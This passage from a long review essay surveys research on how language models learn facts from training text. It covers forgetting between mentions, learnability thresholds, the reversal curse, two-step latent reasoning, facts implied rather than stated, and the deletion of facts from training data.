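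All 120 passages went into the training text, so none could serve as a control. Some of the gain may have come from the model learning how GPT-4 writes about invented governments, as happened with the fictional documents of Kirchenbauer and colleagues. But a general effect like this would not easily explain why the probability jumped after each mention of a particular passage.

### How quickly the gain fades

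Retention fell roughly in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of steps since the last peak:

R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a × log₁₀(t₂ / t₁)

Here R is retention and a is the decay constant. If a is 0.25, retention drops by 25 percentage points between step 10 and step 100, and by another 25 between step 100 and step 1,000. The paper calls this a power law, but this line crosses zero, which a power law approaches without reaching.

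The table gives the decay constants for the 7-billion-parameter model, resumed from two points in its pretraining.

| Probe | Identical passages, 500 billion tokens | Paraphrased passages, 500 billion tokens | Identical passages, 1.5 trillion tokens | Paraphrased passages, 1.5 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact sentence | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Paraphrase | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
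| Combined sentences | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

Identical passages produced larger gains, but these mostly faded faster. By the end, both kinds of passage had raised the log probability by similar amounts. Chang and colleagues offer this as a reason models improve when developers remove duplicate documents from the training data. The evidence is modest. At 1.5 trillion tokens, the advantage of paraphrased passages was gone for one type of probe and reversed for another. The two conditions also used different sets of forty passages, which may have differed in difficulty.

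### The learnability threshold

If the line continues downwards, it shows when the gain will be gone. For exact sentences from identical passages, in the model resumed at 500 billion tokens, the paper puts this point at 11.02 on a logarithmic scale of tokens. The logarithm must be base 10, since a natural logarithm would give 61,000 tokens, a small fraction of a single step. The point is therefore at 105 billion tokens, or about 25,000 steps.

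Chang and colleagues define the learnability threshold as the longest gap between mentions of a fact at which the gains from each mention can still accumulate. If the gaps are longer, each gain disappears before the next mention, and the model never learns the fact however long it trains. In Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining text, a fact would need about 57 evenly spaced mentions to keep the gaps under 105 billion tokens.

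A gap below the threshold doesn't guarantee the model will learn the fact. In this example, retention after t steps is about 0.25 × log₁₀(25,000 / t). Suppose each mention adds 0.5 to the log probability (in natural logarithms) and each gain fades separately according to this formula. The total then levels off, because mentions from more than 25,000 steps ago contribute nothing.

| Steps between mentions | Share of a gain left at the next mention | Long-run total left just before each mention | Increase in probability |
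|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 13.4 | 630,000 times |
| 1,000 | 35% | 1.2 | 3.4 times |
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.06 | 1.06 times |
| 30,000 | 0% | 0 | None |

A fact that appears every 10,000 steps is well inside the threshold, but in the long run its probability would be only 6% higher than if the text had never mentioned it. The calculation assumes that gains add up in this simple way. Chang and colleagues tested only gaps of 100 steps, so their data can't confirm this assumption for longer gaps.

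The threshold is also extrapolated from about 1,500 measured steps to 25,000. For the same model, the estimates range from 72 billion to 1.15 trillion tokens, depending on the type of probe, the wording of the passages and the stage of pretraining. In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, that range corresponds to about 5 to 80 mentions.

### Later evidence on forgetting

*How do language models learn facts?* reports results consistent with small gains that fade, but its model forgot more. The researchers trained a model on synthetic biographies and then fine-tuned it on biographies of new people. Within a few hundred steps, its performance on the original people collapsed, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing some of the old biographies back in prevented only part of the loss. The paper suggests that the model forgot more because its training text changed more abruptly than in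 Chang and colleagues' experiment, where nearly all of the text stayed the same.

The effect of batch size is less settled. When Chang and colleagues cut the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128, each mention produced a larger gain, but the gain faded faster and the threshold fell to between 1.7 and 8.7 billion tokens. They concluded that large batches help a model acquire facts. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, small models trained with batches of 256, 512 and 1,024 sequences followed the same general trend, and the smaller batches led to slightly more correct answers. This later study covered a much narrower range of batch sizes, and it measured whether the models could produce the facts, while Chang and colleagues measured only log probabilities.

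### Memorized but not extractable

A model can also memorize a statement of a fact perfectly and still fail to answer a question about it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested them on questions about the other half. The models had to answer these from what they had learned from the biographies.

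| Biographies of each person in pretraining | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One wording, with the sentences in the same order for everyone | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, in random orders | 96.6% |

Repeating a single wording more times didn't help. One model with 682 million parameters trained on each biography 1,350 times and could predict the first token of each attribute with more than 99% accuracy. But after fine-tuning, it could answer almost no questions about the people in the test.

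The 9.7% comes mostly from birth dates, which the models got right 33% of the time and which come right after the person's name in the fixed order. To find out why this mattered, Allen-Zhu and Li trained classifiers to read each attribute from the model's activations at several points in a biography. When the model had been trained on one wording in a fixed order, a classifier could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to almost 100%.

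The model had therefore linked the employer to all of the preceding text. It had learned something like "the person born on 2 October 1996 in Princeton who studied communications at MIT worked for Meta", and a question that contains only Forger's name leaves out most of that text. When the training data described each person in five wordings, with the facts in random orders, the classifiers could identify all six attributes with nearly 100% accuracy before the text had stated any of them, so the model had linked them to the name.

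Besides varying the wording, another remedy is to train on questions along with the biographies. Models that trained on the biographies and on questions about half of the people at the same time correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even when the biographies used one fixed wording. But four fifths of the training entries were questions, and the models learned from the questions first, then connected what they had learned to the biographies.

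The models also did better on people with a single biography when the training text included varied biographies of other people, whom Allen-Zhu and Li call celebrities. Ordinary web text covers many such people, so complete failure after 1,350 mentions is less likely there. A hundred copies of one press release could still teach a model less about a person than five independent articles.

### The plateau before the first facts

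Even with varied wording, early mentions may teach a new model nothing about the people they name. *How do language models learn facts?* followed a model with 44 million parameters from the start of its training. The text almost never repeated a biography word for word, and the tests used sentence templates that the model had not seen for that person. Learning went through three phases:

1. The model quickly learned how common each answer is, for instance which cities appear as birthplaces.
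2. Its performance then stayed level, no better than that of a perfect guesser who knows nothing about any individual.
3. It began to learn the facts about each person.

The length of the second phase depended on the number of people, N:

end of the plateau ≈ 0.43 × N^0.81 steps

With 64,000 people, this gives about 3,400 steps. Each step used 128 biographies, so the model was trained on about seven biographies of each person before it learned any facts about them. With 16,000 people the formula gives about nine biographies per person, and with 256,000 about five. If the plateau were only the time needed to repeat each person's biography often enough, the number per person would be about the same in all three cases.

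During the plateau, the model was developing the ability to look facts up. To predict a birthplace, it had to use the name earlier in the sentence, but at first it relied mostly on the words around the blank, such as "is a native of". The experimenters tested this by training a new model that used the attention patterns of a fully trained one. These patterns determine how much each earlier token contributes to a prediction. The new model learned without a plateau.

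The mentions in this phase therefore prepare the model to learn about everyone, and some people can account for more of these mentions than others. The plateau was shorter when some people appeared much more often than the rest. Training on a small group first and adding the others later also increased how much the model had learned by the end, especially when there were many people to learn about.

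OLMo had already been trained on at least 168 billion tokens when Chang and colleagues inserted their passages, so it had probably passed this stage. That would explain why one passage immediately raised the log probability. The earliest version of the 1-billion-parameter model responded much more erratically than later versions, and Chang and colleagues suggest that smaller models may need more text before they can learn facts reliably.

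In the third phase, as soon as the model began to learn facts about the people in its training text, it also began to give confident wrong answers about people who weren't in it. Its loss on those people rose above the perfect guesser's. An experimenter who used control facts would see the model become more confident about those facts too, without answering correctly any more often.

### When hundreds of mentions teach almost nothing

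In the biography experiments so far, the models trained almost entirely on biographies. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* mixed synthetic biographies with ordinary web text and varied the mixing ratio, the share of tokens that come from the biographies. A model counted as knowing a fact if greedy decoding correctly completed a sentence such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is".

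A model with 70 million parameters, trained on 32 billion tokens, learned almost none of the facts about 320,000 people when the mixing ratio was 25% or less. Its accuracy rose steadily only above 30%. For a model with 410 million parameters and 1.28 million people to learn about, accuracy stayed near zero up to a ratio of 30% and reached 80% at 40%. Model size had a similar effect. At a fixed ratio, accuracy stayed near zero until the model reached a certain size, then rose quickly to over 60%.

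Longer training didn't remove the effect. At a ratio of 20%, the experimenters trained the smaller model on 512 billion tokens and the larger one on 128 billion, and both still knew almost nothing. By the paper's own token figures, the smaller model had read each biography about 3,200 times and the larger one about 200 times. (The paper prints approximately these two counts the other way round.)

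Forgetting between mentions seems unlikely to be the main cause. For the smaller model, the average gap between two biographies of the same person was about 160 million tokens, less than a tenth of the shortest threshold that Chang and colleagues estimated. But their models were much larger, so the comparison is rough.

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* explains the result by the model's limited capacity. Training reduces the average loss over all of the text, so a model that has room for only some of what it reads does best to store whatever reduces the loss most. Suppose one unit of capacity would reduce the loss on biographies by 0.010 and the loss on web text by 0.003. With a mixing ratio of r, storing biographies is worthwhile if

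0.010 × r > 0.003 × (1 − r)

which is true when r is above 23%. Below that, the model does better to use the unit for web text, and the same applies to the next unit until the gains from web text shrink. A larger model has already learned the most useful patterns in web text, so an extra unit might reduce the loss there by only 0.001. The biographies then become worth storing at a ratio of 9%.

The theory predicts that a model will learn more facts if some of the people are removed from its training data. With half as many people at the same ratio, each person appears twice as often, so a unit of capacity spent on their facts reduces the loss on biographies by 0.020, and the critical ratio drops to 13%. In experiments, deleting a random part of the biographies did increase the number of facts the models learned. Adding shorter versions of the biographies, which state the same facts in fewer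 tokens, also helped.

The jump is probably so sharp because all the people appear equally often, so their facts become worth storing at about the same ratio. Real facts vary greatly in frequency, so a model should pick them up more gradually, starting with the most common ones. The critical ratios of 20% to 40% also come from very small models trained on an unusually dense set of facts. The paper found similar jumps in models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and its theory predicts lower critical ratios for larger models.

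In the experiment, the model also needed more total mentions of each fact when the mentions made up a small share of the text. If the number needed were fixed, halving the mixing ratio would double the training time, because the biographies would appear half as often. Training time roughly followed this pattern at ratios above 40%, but rose much faster below that. At 25%, the model needed more than 2.9 times as many steps as a power-law extrapolation from higher ratios predicted.

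### The same fact under another name

Mentions can also refer to a person by different names. For example, the musician David Guetta has also released music as Jack Back. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can use a fact when the question contains a less common name. They took alternative names from Wikipedia's redirects, which send a reader who looks up "NYT" to the article on *The New York Times*. They tested 13 models on their dataset, RedirectQA, which covers 14,672 facts.

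Pythia 12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ but answered that Jack Back, an alias of Guetta's, was an actor. In a preliminary test on another set of questions, changing the name changed whether Pythia's answer was correct in 23.7% of 14,489 pairs. The model failed under the other name in 40% of the cases where it answered correctly under the usual name, and succeeded under the other name in 8% of the cases where it failed under the usual one.

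On RedirectQA, small differences in spelling, such as "J M Coetzee" for "J. M. Coetzee", usually had little effect. Models had more trouble with aliases and abbreviations, especially initials. Larger models were often more consistent than smaller ones of the same family, but no model was fully consistent, including GPT-4o-mini, the only commercial model tested.

Nishida and colleagues also counted how often each name appeared in the pretraining text for ten of the models. They compared how often the name used in a question appeared with how often the person or thing appeared under all its names combined. The counts include passages that mention a name without stating the fact.

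For Pythia 12B, the total frequency predicted accuracy on questions that used alternative names even when the researchers controlled for the frequency of the particular name, with a partial correlation of 0.15. The partial correlation for the particular name, controlling for the total, was 0.06. In the largest OLMo 2 model, the particular name had the higher correlation, at 0.11 compared with 0.07 for the total. These correlations are weak, but they suggest that training on text about Guetta helps a model answer questions about Jack Back, though less than training on text that uses the name Jack Back would.

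The models may not have connected the names. When asked directly whether two names referred to the same person or thing, Pythia 12B was 52% accurate, where guessing would score 50%. But it did no better on small spelling variants than on aliases, although the variants had caused fewer errors on the factual questions. The model's ability to match names when asked directly therefore doesn't explain which names cause errors.

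### Why no single number is enough

Kokotajlo guessed that each name GPT-3 recognised had appeared a hundred or a thousand times in its training text. A hundred mentions spread evenly over 300 billion tokens are 3 billion tokens apart. That gap is far below the threshold of 105 billion tokens estimated for exact sentences with OLMo's normal batch size. With the smaller batch, the threshold was 2.8 billion, so the same hundred mentions would leave no lasting gain.

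The other experiments show equally large differences. A small model trained on biographies alone began learning after about seven varied biographies per person, but about 3,200 were not enough for a model of similar size when four fifths of its training text came from the web. A much larger model trained on 1,350 identical biographies learned to recite the text but could not answer questions about it.

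The number of mentions a model needs also depends on the task. In Davidson and colleagues' experiments, models could confirm an invented fact before they could produce it, so a verification test would give a smaller number than a generation test. A question about Jack Back may require more mentions than the same question about David Guetta.

An experimenter can still give a useful answer for a particular case. For an invented composer's birthplace, the answer might be how many differently worded mentions per billion tokens a model of a given size needs to name the right town half of the time.

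## Learning a fact that was never stated

A model can answer a question correctly even though no passage in its training text states the answer. Suppose one document contains "Ilse Varro was born in the same village as Aldo Renzi" and another contains "Aldo Renzi was born in San Marino". A model trained on both could arrive at Varro's birthplace in three ways:

1. Training on the two sentences could itself raise the probability of "San Marino" after "Ilse Varro was born in". The conclusion would then be in the weights before anyone asked for it.
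2. The model could store only the two premises and combine them when it reads the question. This would happen within a single forward pass, the computation that turns a text into probabilities for the next token.
3. The model could write out both premises and draw the conclusion from its own text. Researchers call this written reasoning a chain of thought.

A tester can rule out written reasoning by making the model answer immediately. It is harder to tell whether the model stored the conclusion or combines the premises when asked. To test this, the tester can train the model further on text that gives Renzi's birthplace as Malta. The model should then say that Varro was born in Malta too if it combines the premises, but still say San Marino if it stored the conclusion separately.

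A fact's assertion probability can depend heavily on whether the prompt allows reasoning. Suppose the model gives "San Marino" a probability of 0.01 when it has to answer at once. When it can reason in writing, it recalls the first premise with a probability of 0.8, then the second with 0.7, and then draws the right conclusion with 0.95. The probability of a correct answer by this route is

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.53

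### Birds, robins and fish

If training drew conclusions by itself, a model trained on "birds can fly" should become more confident that robins can fly. Porada, Sordoni and Cheung (2021), in *Does Pre-training Induce Systematic Inference?*, tested this on BERT, which learns by filling in hidden words. They pretrained a BERT model for a million steps and saved 20 versions of it along the way. They then added general statements such as "A bird can fly" to a batch of training text, updated the weights once, and measured the effect on related sentences:

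change = log p(word) after the update − log p(word) before the update

Each of the 711 test cases had a control built from a similar category. The control for "A robin is a bird", for example, was "A robin is a fish".

The update made the general statement more probable. But in the later versions of the model, it raised the probability of the correct statement about robins' abilities no more than that of the control. Throughout the second half of pretraining, it increased the probability of "A robin is a fish" more than that of "A robin is a bird". Porada and colleagues concluded that BERT picks up such knowledge from words that appear together rather than by inference.

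"Birds can fly" doesn't entail that a robin is a bird, so the result about what robins can do is the better test of inference. After fine-tuning on similar examples, the same model could apply the rule when the general statement was in its input, judging with 89% accuracy whether a specific statement was true.

A single update to a small model is a demanding test. In Chang and colleagues' experiment with OLMo, log probabilities kept rising for several steps after each mention, and they rose even for conclusions that required combining several sentences. But those sentences were all in the same passage, which later experiments suggest makes inference much easier.

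### The reversal curse

Inferring "B is A" from "A is B" is an even shorter step. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether models make this inference, using invented people such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". The name always came before the description in 30 of the facts, and after it in another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. A third set of facts appeared in both orders, to help the model learn that such sentences can be reversed.

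After fine-tuning, the largest GPT-3 model answered newly worded questions as follows.

| Order in the training text | Correct in the same order | Correct in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Accuracy could stay low even if the correct name had become slightly more probable, so the researchers also compared the log probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training text. They found no significant difference over 12 runs with four sizes of GPT-3. In 11 of the 12 runs, the random name was slightly more probable on average. A test with 30 facts might have missed a small gain, but training on facts in one order left results for the other order at or very near the baseline.

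A reader with consistent beliefs could not react this way. For a name n and a description d,

P(n | d) = P(d | n) × P(n) / P(d)

Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely names, and the description initially has a 0.001% chance of fitting each one. If a sentence raises that chance to 50% for Barrington, a reader who later sees only the description should give her name a probability of about 0.00005/0.00006, or 83%, up from 0.01% before reading the sentence.

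A language model need not follow this formula, because "Barrington is the director" and "The director is Barrington" are different strings. When the model trains on a sentence with the name first, the loss contains the probability of the description given the name. Training raises that probability, but nothing in the loss for that sentence pushes up the probability of the name given the description, even though raising it would help the model predict later sentences. Berglund and colleagues call the update "myopic", and they offer this explanation only as a sketch.

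The training method affects how well models reverse facts. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which is trained to fill in missing stretches of text, scored about 80% on a reversal task on which Llama scored 0%. A modified fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 percentage points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues also greatly improved reversal by training models on text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact in the backwards text. They note that the problem persists even with trillions of training tokens, because most facts are rare and the text may state them in only one order.

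Berglund and colleagues found a similar gap for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when asked about the parents it had named, it could name the celebrity child only 33% of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. This is weaker evidence because the researchers did not know how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training text.

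A sentence that states a fact in reverse order still states that fact, so the reversal curse is a failure to learn from a literal mention. Longer inferences require more than reversing a sentence, and there is little reason to expect a model to make them automatically during ordinary training.

Training on a statement can still change what a model does. In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues trained Llama models on instructions of the form "Answer this question with this answer". For 1,000 of the 1,100 instructions, the training text also contained an example of the question with its required answer. The models gave the required answer to more than 80% of the other 100 questions, for which they had seen only the instructions. When the instruction named the answer before the question, they succeeded less than 7% of the time.

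### Two-step questions

To answer "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", a model has to find that Russ is married to Hay and then find where Hay was born. Hay is the bridge entity, the person or thing that connects the two facts. In a single forward pass, Llama 3 8B runs the question through 32 layers in a fixed order. If it retrieves "Hay" in layer 20, but the weights that supply Hay's birthplace are in layer 10, it can't retrieve the birthplace in that pass. The model has to retrieve the bridge entity early enough, and in a form that later layers can use to look up the second fact.

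Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, invented 693 pairs of facts like those about Russ and Hay. They wrote each fact in 30 wordings and put it in its own document. For 450 pairs, the training text also included the two-step question and its answer, to teach the model how to combine facts. For the other 243, it included only the separate facts.

Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all learned the separate facts. They could answer many of the new two-step questions when they reasoned in writing, but their accuracy was no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. In the two open models, the loss on the correct city was about the same as on a random city from the other answers, so training on the premises had not noticeably raised the probability of the conclusion.

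Layer order can't explain the whole failure. If training placed the facts in random layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order, so accuracy should be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order by training only the lower layers on facts like Russ's marriage and only higher layers on facts like Hay's birthplace. Accuracy stayed near chance. They then added a training objective that rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity in a middle layer. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

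Their proposed explanation is that the model learns about Hay in two roles, as an output after "Russ is married to" and as an input in "Hay was born in". The activations that make the model write "Hay" may not be the ones that retrieve facts about Hay. Once the model has written the name, it can read it as an input.

Other results suggest that writing out the bridge entity is important. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) reports that telling Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to think step by step without writing anything down did not help it combine facts silently, and its score stayed low, at 6.1%. When it reasoned in writing, 96.0% of its failures were caused by a wrong bridge entity.

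In two settings, Balesni and colleagues' models could combine facts without writing out the intermediate step. In the first, both facts appeared in the same training document. The birthplace comes after Russ's name, so training can link the two directly and the model doesn't need to look up Hay. This may also be why Chang and colleagues' passages could raise the probability of conclusions that combined several sentences.

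The other case was when one of the facts came from pretraining. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B new facts such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala", then asked who created her favourite language or when it first came out. The model knew over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the facts about Scala and the other real things. It answered roughly 20% of the two-step questions, so it could combine perhaps a third of the pairs of facts it knew. Balesni and colleagues found this surprising and could not fully explain why a real second fact helps.

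These results don't show how often a much larger model can combine facts without writing out the steps. Larger models seem to do better on two-step questions about real people and places, but some of their training documents may already state the answers. Balesni and colleagues also cite work that traced the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and found both genuine two-step reasoning and shortcuts.

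### Clues that reward the right inference

In the experiments where inference failed, a model could predict all of the training sentences about the tested facts without drawing the conclusion. For example, knowing that Russ's spouse comes from a certain city doesn't make "Russ is married to Hay" any easier to predict. In *Connecting the Dots*, by contrast, a model can predict the distances in its training documents much better if it treats "City 50337" as Paris, so training rewards learning that fact even though no document states it.

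The pretrained model already knows roughly how far Paris is from Sydney and other cities. One plausible explanation is that each document slightly strengthens the connection between the label "City 50337" and this existing knowledge of Paris. After enough documents, the label would have much the same effect on the model as the name "Paris". The fine-tuned model could then also answer questions about which country City 50337 is in and what people eat there.

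Models can learn functions in a similar way. *Connecting the Dots* trained GPT-3.5 on pairs of numbers x and f(x), for example 3 and 17 for the function f(x) = x + 14. The training text contained only examples, but the model could often write out a definition of the function and could also compute its inverse.

These abilities were unreliable. GPT-3.5 never learned some of the functions, and models predicted new examples more reliably than they stated the rule behind them. In an informal follow-up, one of the researchers found a correlation of only about 0.16 between how well models applied each function to numbers outside the training range and how well they defined it. A model that predicts f(x) correctly may therefore be unable to say what f is. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the tasks where the researchers compared them.

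GPT-3.5 also learned more from training on the documents than from reading them in the prompt. O'Neill and colleagues found the opposite for Zorvathine and similar facts, and so did *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. The type of inference may explain the difference. Reasoning from one clear statement, such as that Zorvathine melts when cooled, takes a short deduction. Identifying a city from noisy distances requires combining many weak clues, and thousands of small weight updates may suit that task.

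### When indirect evidence teaches the wrong rule

A model can fail to learn an unstated fact even when knowing it would make the training text easier to predict. Oba and colleagues' grammar test, WIDET (the Wug InDirect Evidence Test), provides examples. A model that has learned that an invented word refers to a woman can more easily predict "herself" in a sentence such as "[invented word] is painting herself", and could use the same knowledge in a sentence with a different verb.

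Oba and colleagues trained separate models on different numbers of sentences per invented word, from 0 to 100. For four of the seven grammatical patterns, the models learned steadily from sentences with the same structure as the test sentence but different words, though more slowly than from the test sentence itself. They did not learn the other three patterns, including the one with "herself", from such sentences.

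Some sentences meant to show that an invented verb takes an object had the opposite effect. In "every lion hunts what no prey can [invented verb]", the object is "what", which comes before the verb. The model apparently learned from such sentences that nothing follows the verb. The more of them it saw, the more often it preferred "some trees [invented verb]ed" to the correct "some trees [invented verb]ed the car".

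A model can also score well by using general knowledge. In most of the experiments, each invented word was a single new token. With no training sentences about these words, the model scored between 47% and 62% on three patterns that depend on singular and plural. When the researchers instead built the words from familiar pieces, with a normal plural "s", it scored between 81% and 91%. The model could tell from the ending whether a word was plural, so it scored higher even before any training on the words.

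### Text that implies a fact instead of stating it

Zhang, Li and Wu's experiment with invented countries and capitals shows that a model can sometimes learn a fact better from indirect evidence than from direct statements. One set of training text stated the facts, and the other only implied them through passages about the colours of cities.

When predicting the last word of "The capital city of France is colored in green", a model that doesn't know the capital has to choose between the three colours in the passage, so its loss on that word is at best log 3, or about 1.10. A model that knows the capital is Paris, and has read that Paris is green, can bring the loss close to zero. Training on the passage therefore rewards the model for using the fact, whereas training on "The capital of France is Paris" rewards it only for producing "Paris" after "The capital of France is", which it can do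 by associating the words.

To tell these two kinds of learning apart, Zhang, Li and Wu measured two ratios:

comparison ratio = p("Paris" | "The capital city of France is") / p("London" | "The capital city of France is")

negation ratio = p("Paris" | "The capital city of France is") / p("Paris" | "The capital city of France is not")

The examples use real names, but the test used the invented ones. After training on statements, the comparison ratio was high but the negation ratio was close to 1, meaning the models were about as likely to name the capital after "is not" as after "is". After training on the colour passages, both ratios favoured the true statement.

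The table shows how Llama 3 8B used the facts when it had to answer without written reasoning.

| Task | Trained on statements | Trained on colour passages |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 100% | 100% |
| Multiple choice | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Question in the reverse direction | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Comparison of two cities' animals | 65.0% | 84.0% |
| Two-step question | 38.8% | 92.5% |

A test with direct questions would have shown no difference between the models. In the comparison task, the model had to say, for example, which of two cities' famous animals runs faster. Guessing would give about 50%, so the improvement is larger than it looks.

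The score of 92.5% on two-step questions is far above the chance-level accuracy in Balesni and colleagues' experiment, where models also learned invented facts separately. The colour passages may have taught the skill that was missing there, because a model has to identify "the capital city of France" as Paris and then use Paris to find the colour. But even the model trained on statements scored 38.8%, while guessing among 20 animals would give about 5%. Zhang, Li and Wu used far fewer facts and put five worked examples in each prompt, and it isn't clear which differences between the studies matter.

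The two kinds of text also changed different parts of the model. Zhang, Li and Wu restored some layers to their pre-fine-tuning values and retested the model. After training on statements, direct answers depended mainly on the middle layers, while multiple-choice answers depended on the lowest third. After training on colour passages, both depended on the lowest third. This fits the idea that a fact is more useful if the model retrieves it early, because more layers remain to use it.

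It also suggests a way for a model to learn more from ordinary statements. Once the model can predict them perfectly from word associations, the loss can't fall any further, so it stops learning from them. Zhang, Li and Wu therefore reset the upper two thirds of the layers and trained the model on the same statements again. Accuracy on two-step questions rose from 38.8% to 51.2%, still far below the result with colour passages.

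The effect was smaller for real facts. For facts recently added to Wikipedia, accuracy on multi-step questions was 61.3% after training on ordinary statements and 74.6% after training on colour passages. Natural text rarely resembles these passages, which contain all the clues needed to work out the fact. The experiment also tests only one kind of implication, so it doesn't show that implied facts are generally easier to use.

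### Which known facts support new ones

Whether a model can infer a new fact also depends on how it stores the facts it already knows. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, give the example of Mary, who grew up in France, went to French schools and writes books in French. These details statistically support the conclusion that she is a native speaker of French, so a model should guess this even if no text mentions it.

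Researchers tested such inferences using a relation the model already knew, such as the continent of a place. They gave each answer an arbitrary label, such as "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. They then fine-tuned the model on the labels of some places, presented as emblems in a fictional novel, without mentioning continents. A model that had learned that the emblem of Paris was a crab then had to choose the emblem of Munich. No text stated the answer, but the model could infer it from what it knew about continents.

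Before fine-tuning, the researchers measured two properties of each relation. Recall was how often the model gave the correct original answer, such as "Europe" for Paris. Linear readability was how accurately a linear classifier could identify the answer from the model's activations at the end of the place's name. The classifier works well only if the information is in a simple form. The researchers always tested it on places that were not in its training data.

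Linear readability was a better predictor than recall of how often the models chose the right label for new places. In each of 11 open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, its correlation with this rate across 70 relations was between 0.87 and 0.92, compared with 0.63 to 0.74 for recall. Readability's correlation was still 0.79 to 0.86 after controlling for recall, while recall's fell to between 0.40 and 0.58 after controlling for readability.

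A model can therefore state a fact reliably but be unable to build on it. Mehri and Schütze call such facts inert, and facts that support new learning active. The models' mistakes are consistent with this distinction. If a model gave Munich the zebra, for example, which stood for Asia, the researchers checked whether the classifier had ranked Asia among its top three answers for Munich. The classifier's top three accounted for 21.5% of all errors, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the wrong answers among the places. The model's own top three answers before fine-tuning accounted for only 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling.

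The evidence is correlational, so it doesn't prove that making a relation more linearly readable would improve inference. But the correlation persisted when the researchers also controlled for the number of answers, the number of training examples and how often the places appear in pretraining text, and it hardly changed when they replaced the animals with other kinds of labels.

### Deleting every statement of a fact

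Deleting every passage that states a fact should work best for atomic facts, such as a private telephone number. Facts about a well-documented subject are harder to remove, because training can still teach a fact that helps predict the remaining text, as it did with City 50337.

Balesni and colleagues' results suggest that a model may be unable to immediately state a conclusion that follows only from two facts in separate documents. But their models could often reach such conclusions by reasoning in writing. A developer who asks only for immediate answers when checking whether a fact has been deleted could wrongly conclude that the deletion worked, so the tests should also allow the model to reason at length.

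A user can also put missing premises in the prompt, and deleting text from the training data does not prevent this. O'Neill and colleagues' models used facts better when the facts were in the prompt than after training on them.

The developer also has to work out which of the remaining facts would let the model infer the deleted one. Mehri and Schütze's results suggest that testing what the model can recall is a poor way to do this, because it may recall many facts that it can't use to infer others. Linear readability might be a better guide, though they tested it on arbitrary labels rather than deleted facts.

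Deleting whole subject areas would remove more of the clues, but also useful knowledge. It may work for facts that people discovered only through long series of experiments, since a model trained without the results of those experiments would have little to infer them from. But most of the evidence comes from fine-tuning on small sets of facts, so it can't show how much of a deleted fact a model would recover from trillions of tokens of ordinary text.

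## Finding the evidence behind a fact in real training data

To study how a model learns a real fact, such as Dante's birthplace, researchers have to find the relevant passages among millions of documents, whereas they control every mention of a fact they invent. They have counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence, retrained models without such documents, and estimated from a model's weights which passages an answer depends on.

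### Counting documents

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence for the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?" They used an entity linker, a program that matches names in a text to entries in a database, so that "Dante" and "Dante Alighieri" would count as the same person.

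The largest version of BLOOM, the BigScience project's model, answered 25% of quiz questions correctly when its training text contained about 10 documents mentioning both the subject of the question and its answer, and more than 55% when it contained about 10,000. For a question about where Dante was born, these are documents that mention both Dante and Florence. Counting the documents that mention only one of the two predicted accuracy much less well. BLOOM dates from 2022, so these percentages are now mainly of historical interest.

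To check whether questions about rare facts are simply harder, Kandpal and colleagues looked at how well people answered the questions when given the relevant Wikipedia text. People did best on the questions with the fewest training documents, so those questions were probably not harder to understand. But answers about famous subjects may still be easier for a model to guess, which this test couldn't show because people could read the answers.

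*From Data to Knowledge* compared eight small models trained on the same Wikipedia text. It counted a fact as mentioned whenever its subject and object appeared in the same sentence. A model answered correctly if it gave the true statement a higher probability than the same statement with any other answer on a list.

| Model design | Parameters | Correct, fewer than 1,024 mentions | Correct, 1,024 mentions or more |
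|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 209 million | 26.2% | 83.4% |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 28.6% | 87.5% |
| Llama | 208 million | 29.1% | 88.7% |
| Llama | 360 million | 32.7% | 85.4% |
| xLSTM | 247 million | 26.4% | 79.4% |
| xLSTM | 406 million | 29.0% | 82.2% |
| Mamba2 | 172 million | 26.8% | 82.2% |
| Mamba2 | 432 million | 30.5% | 81.4% |

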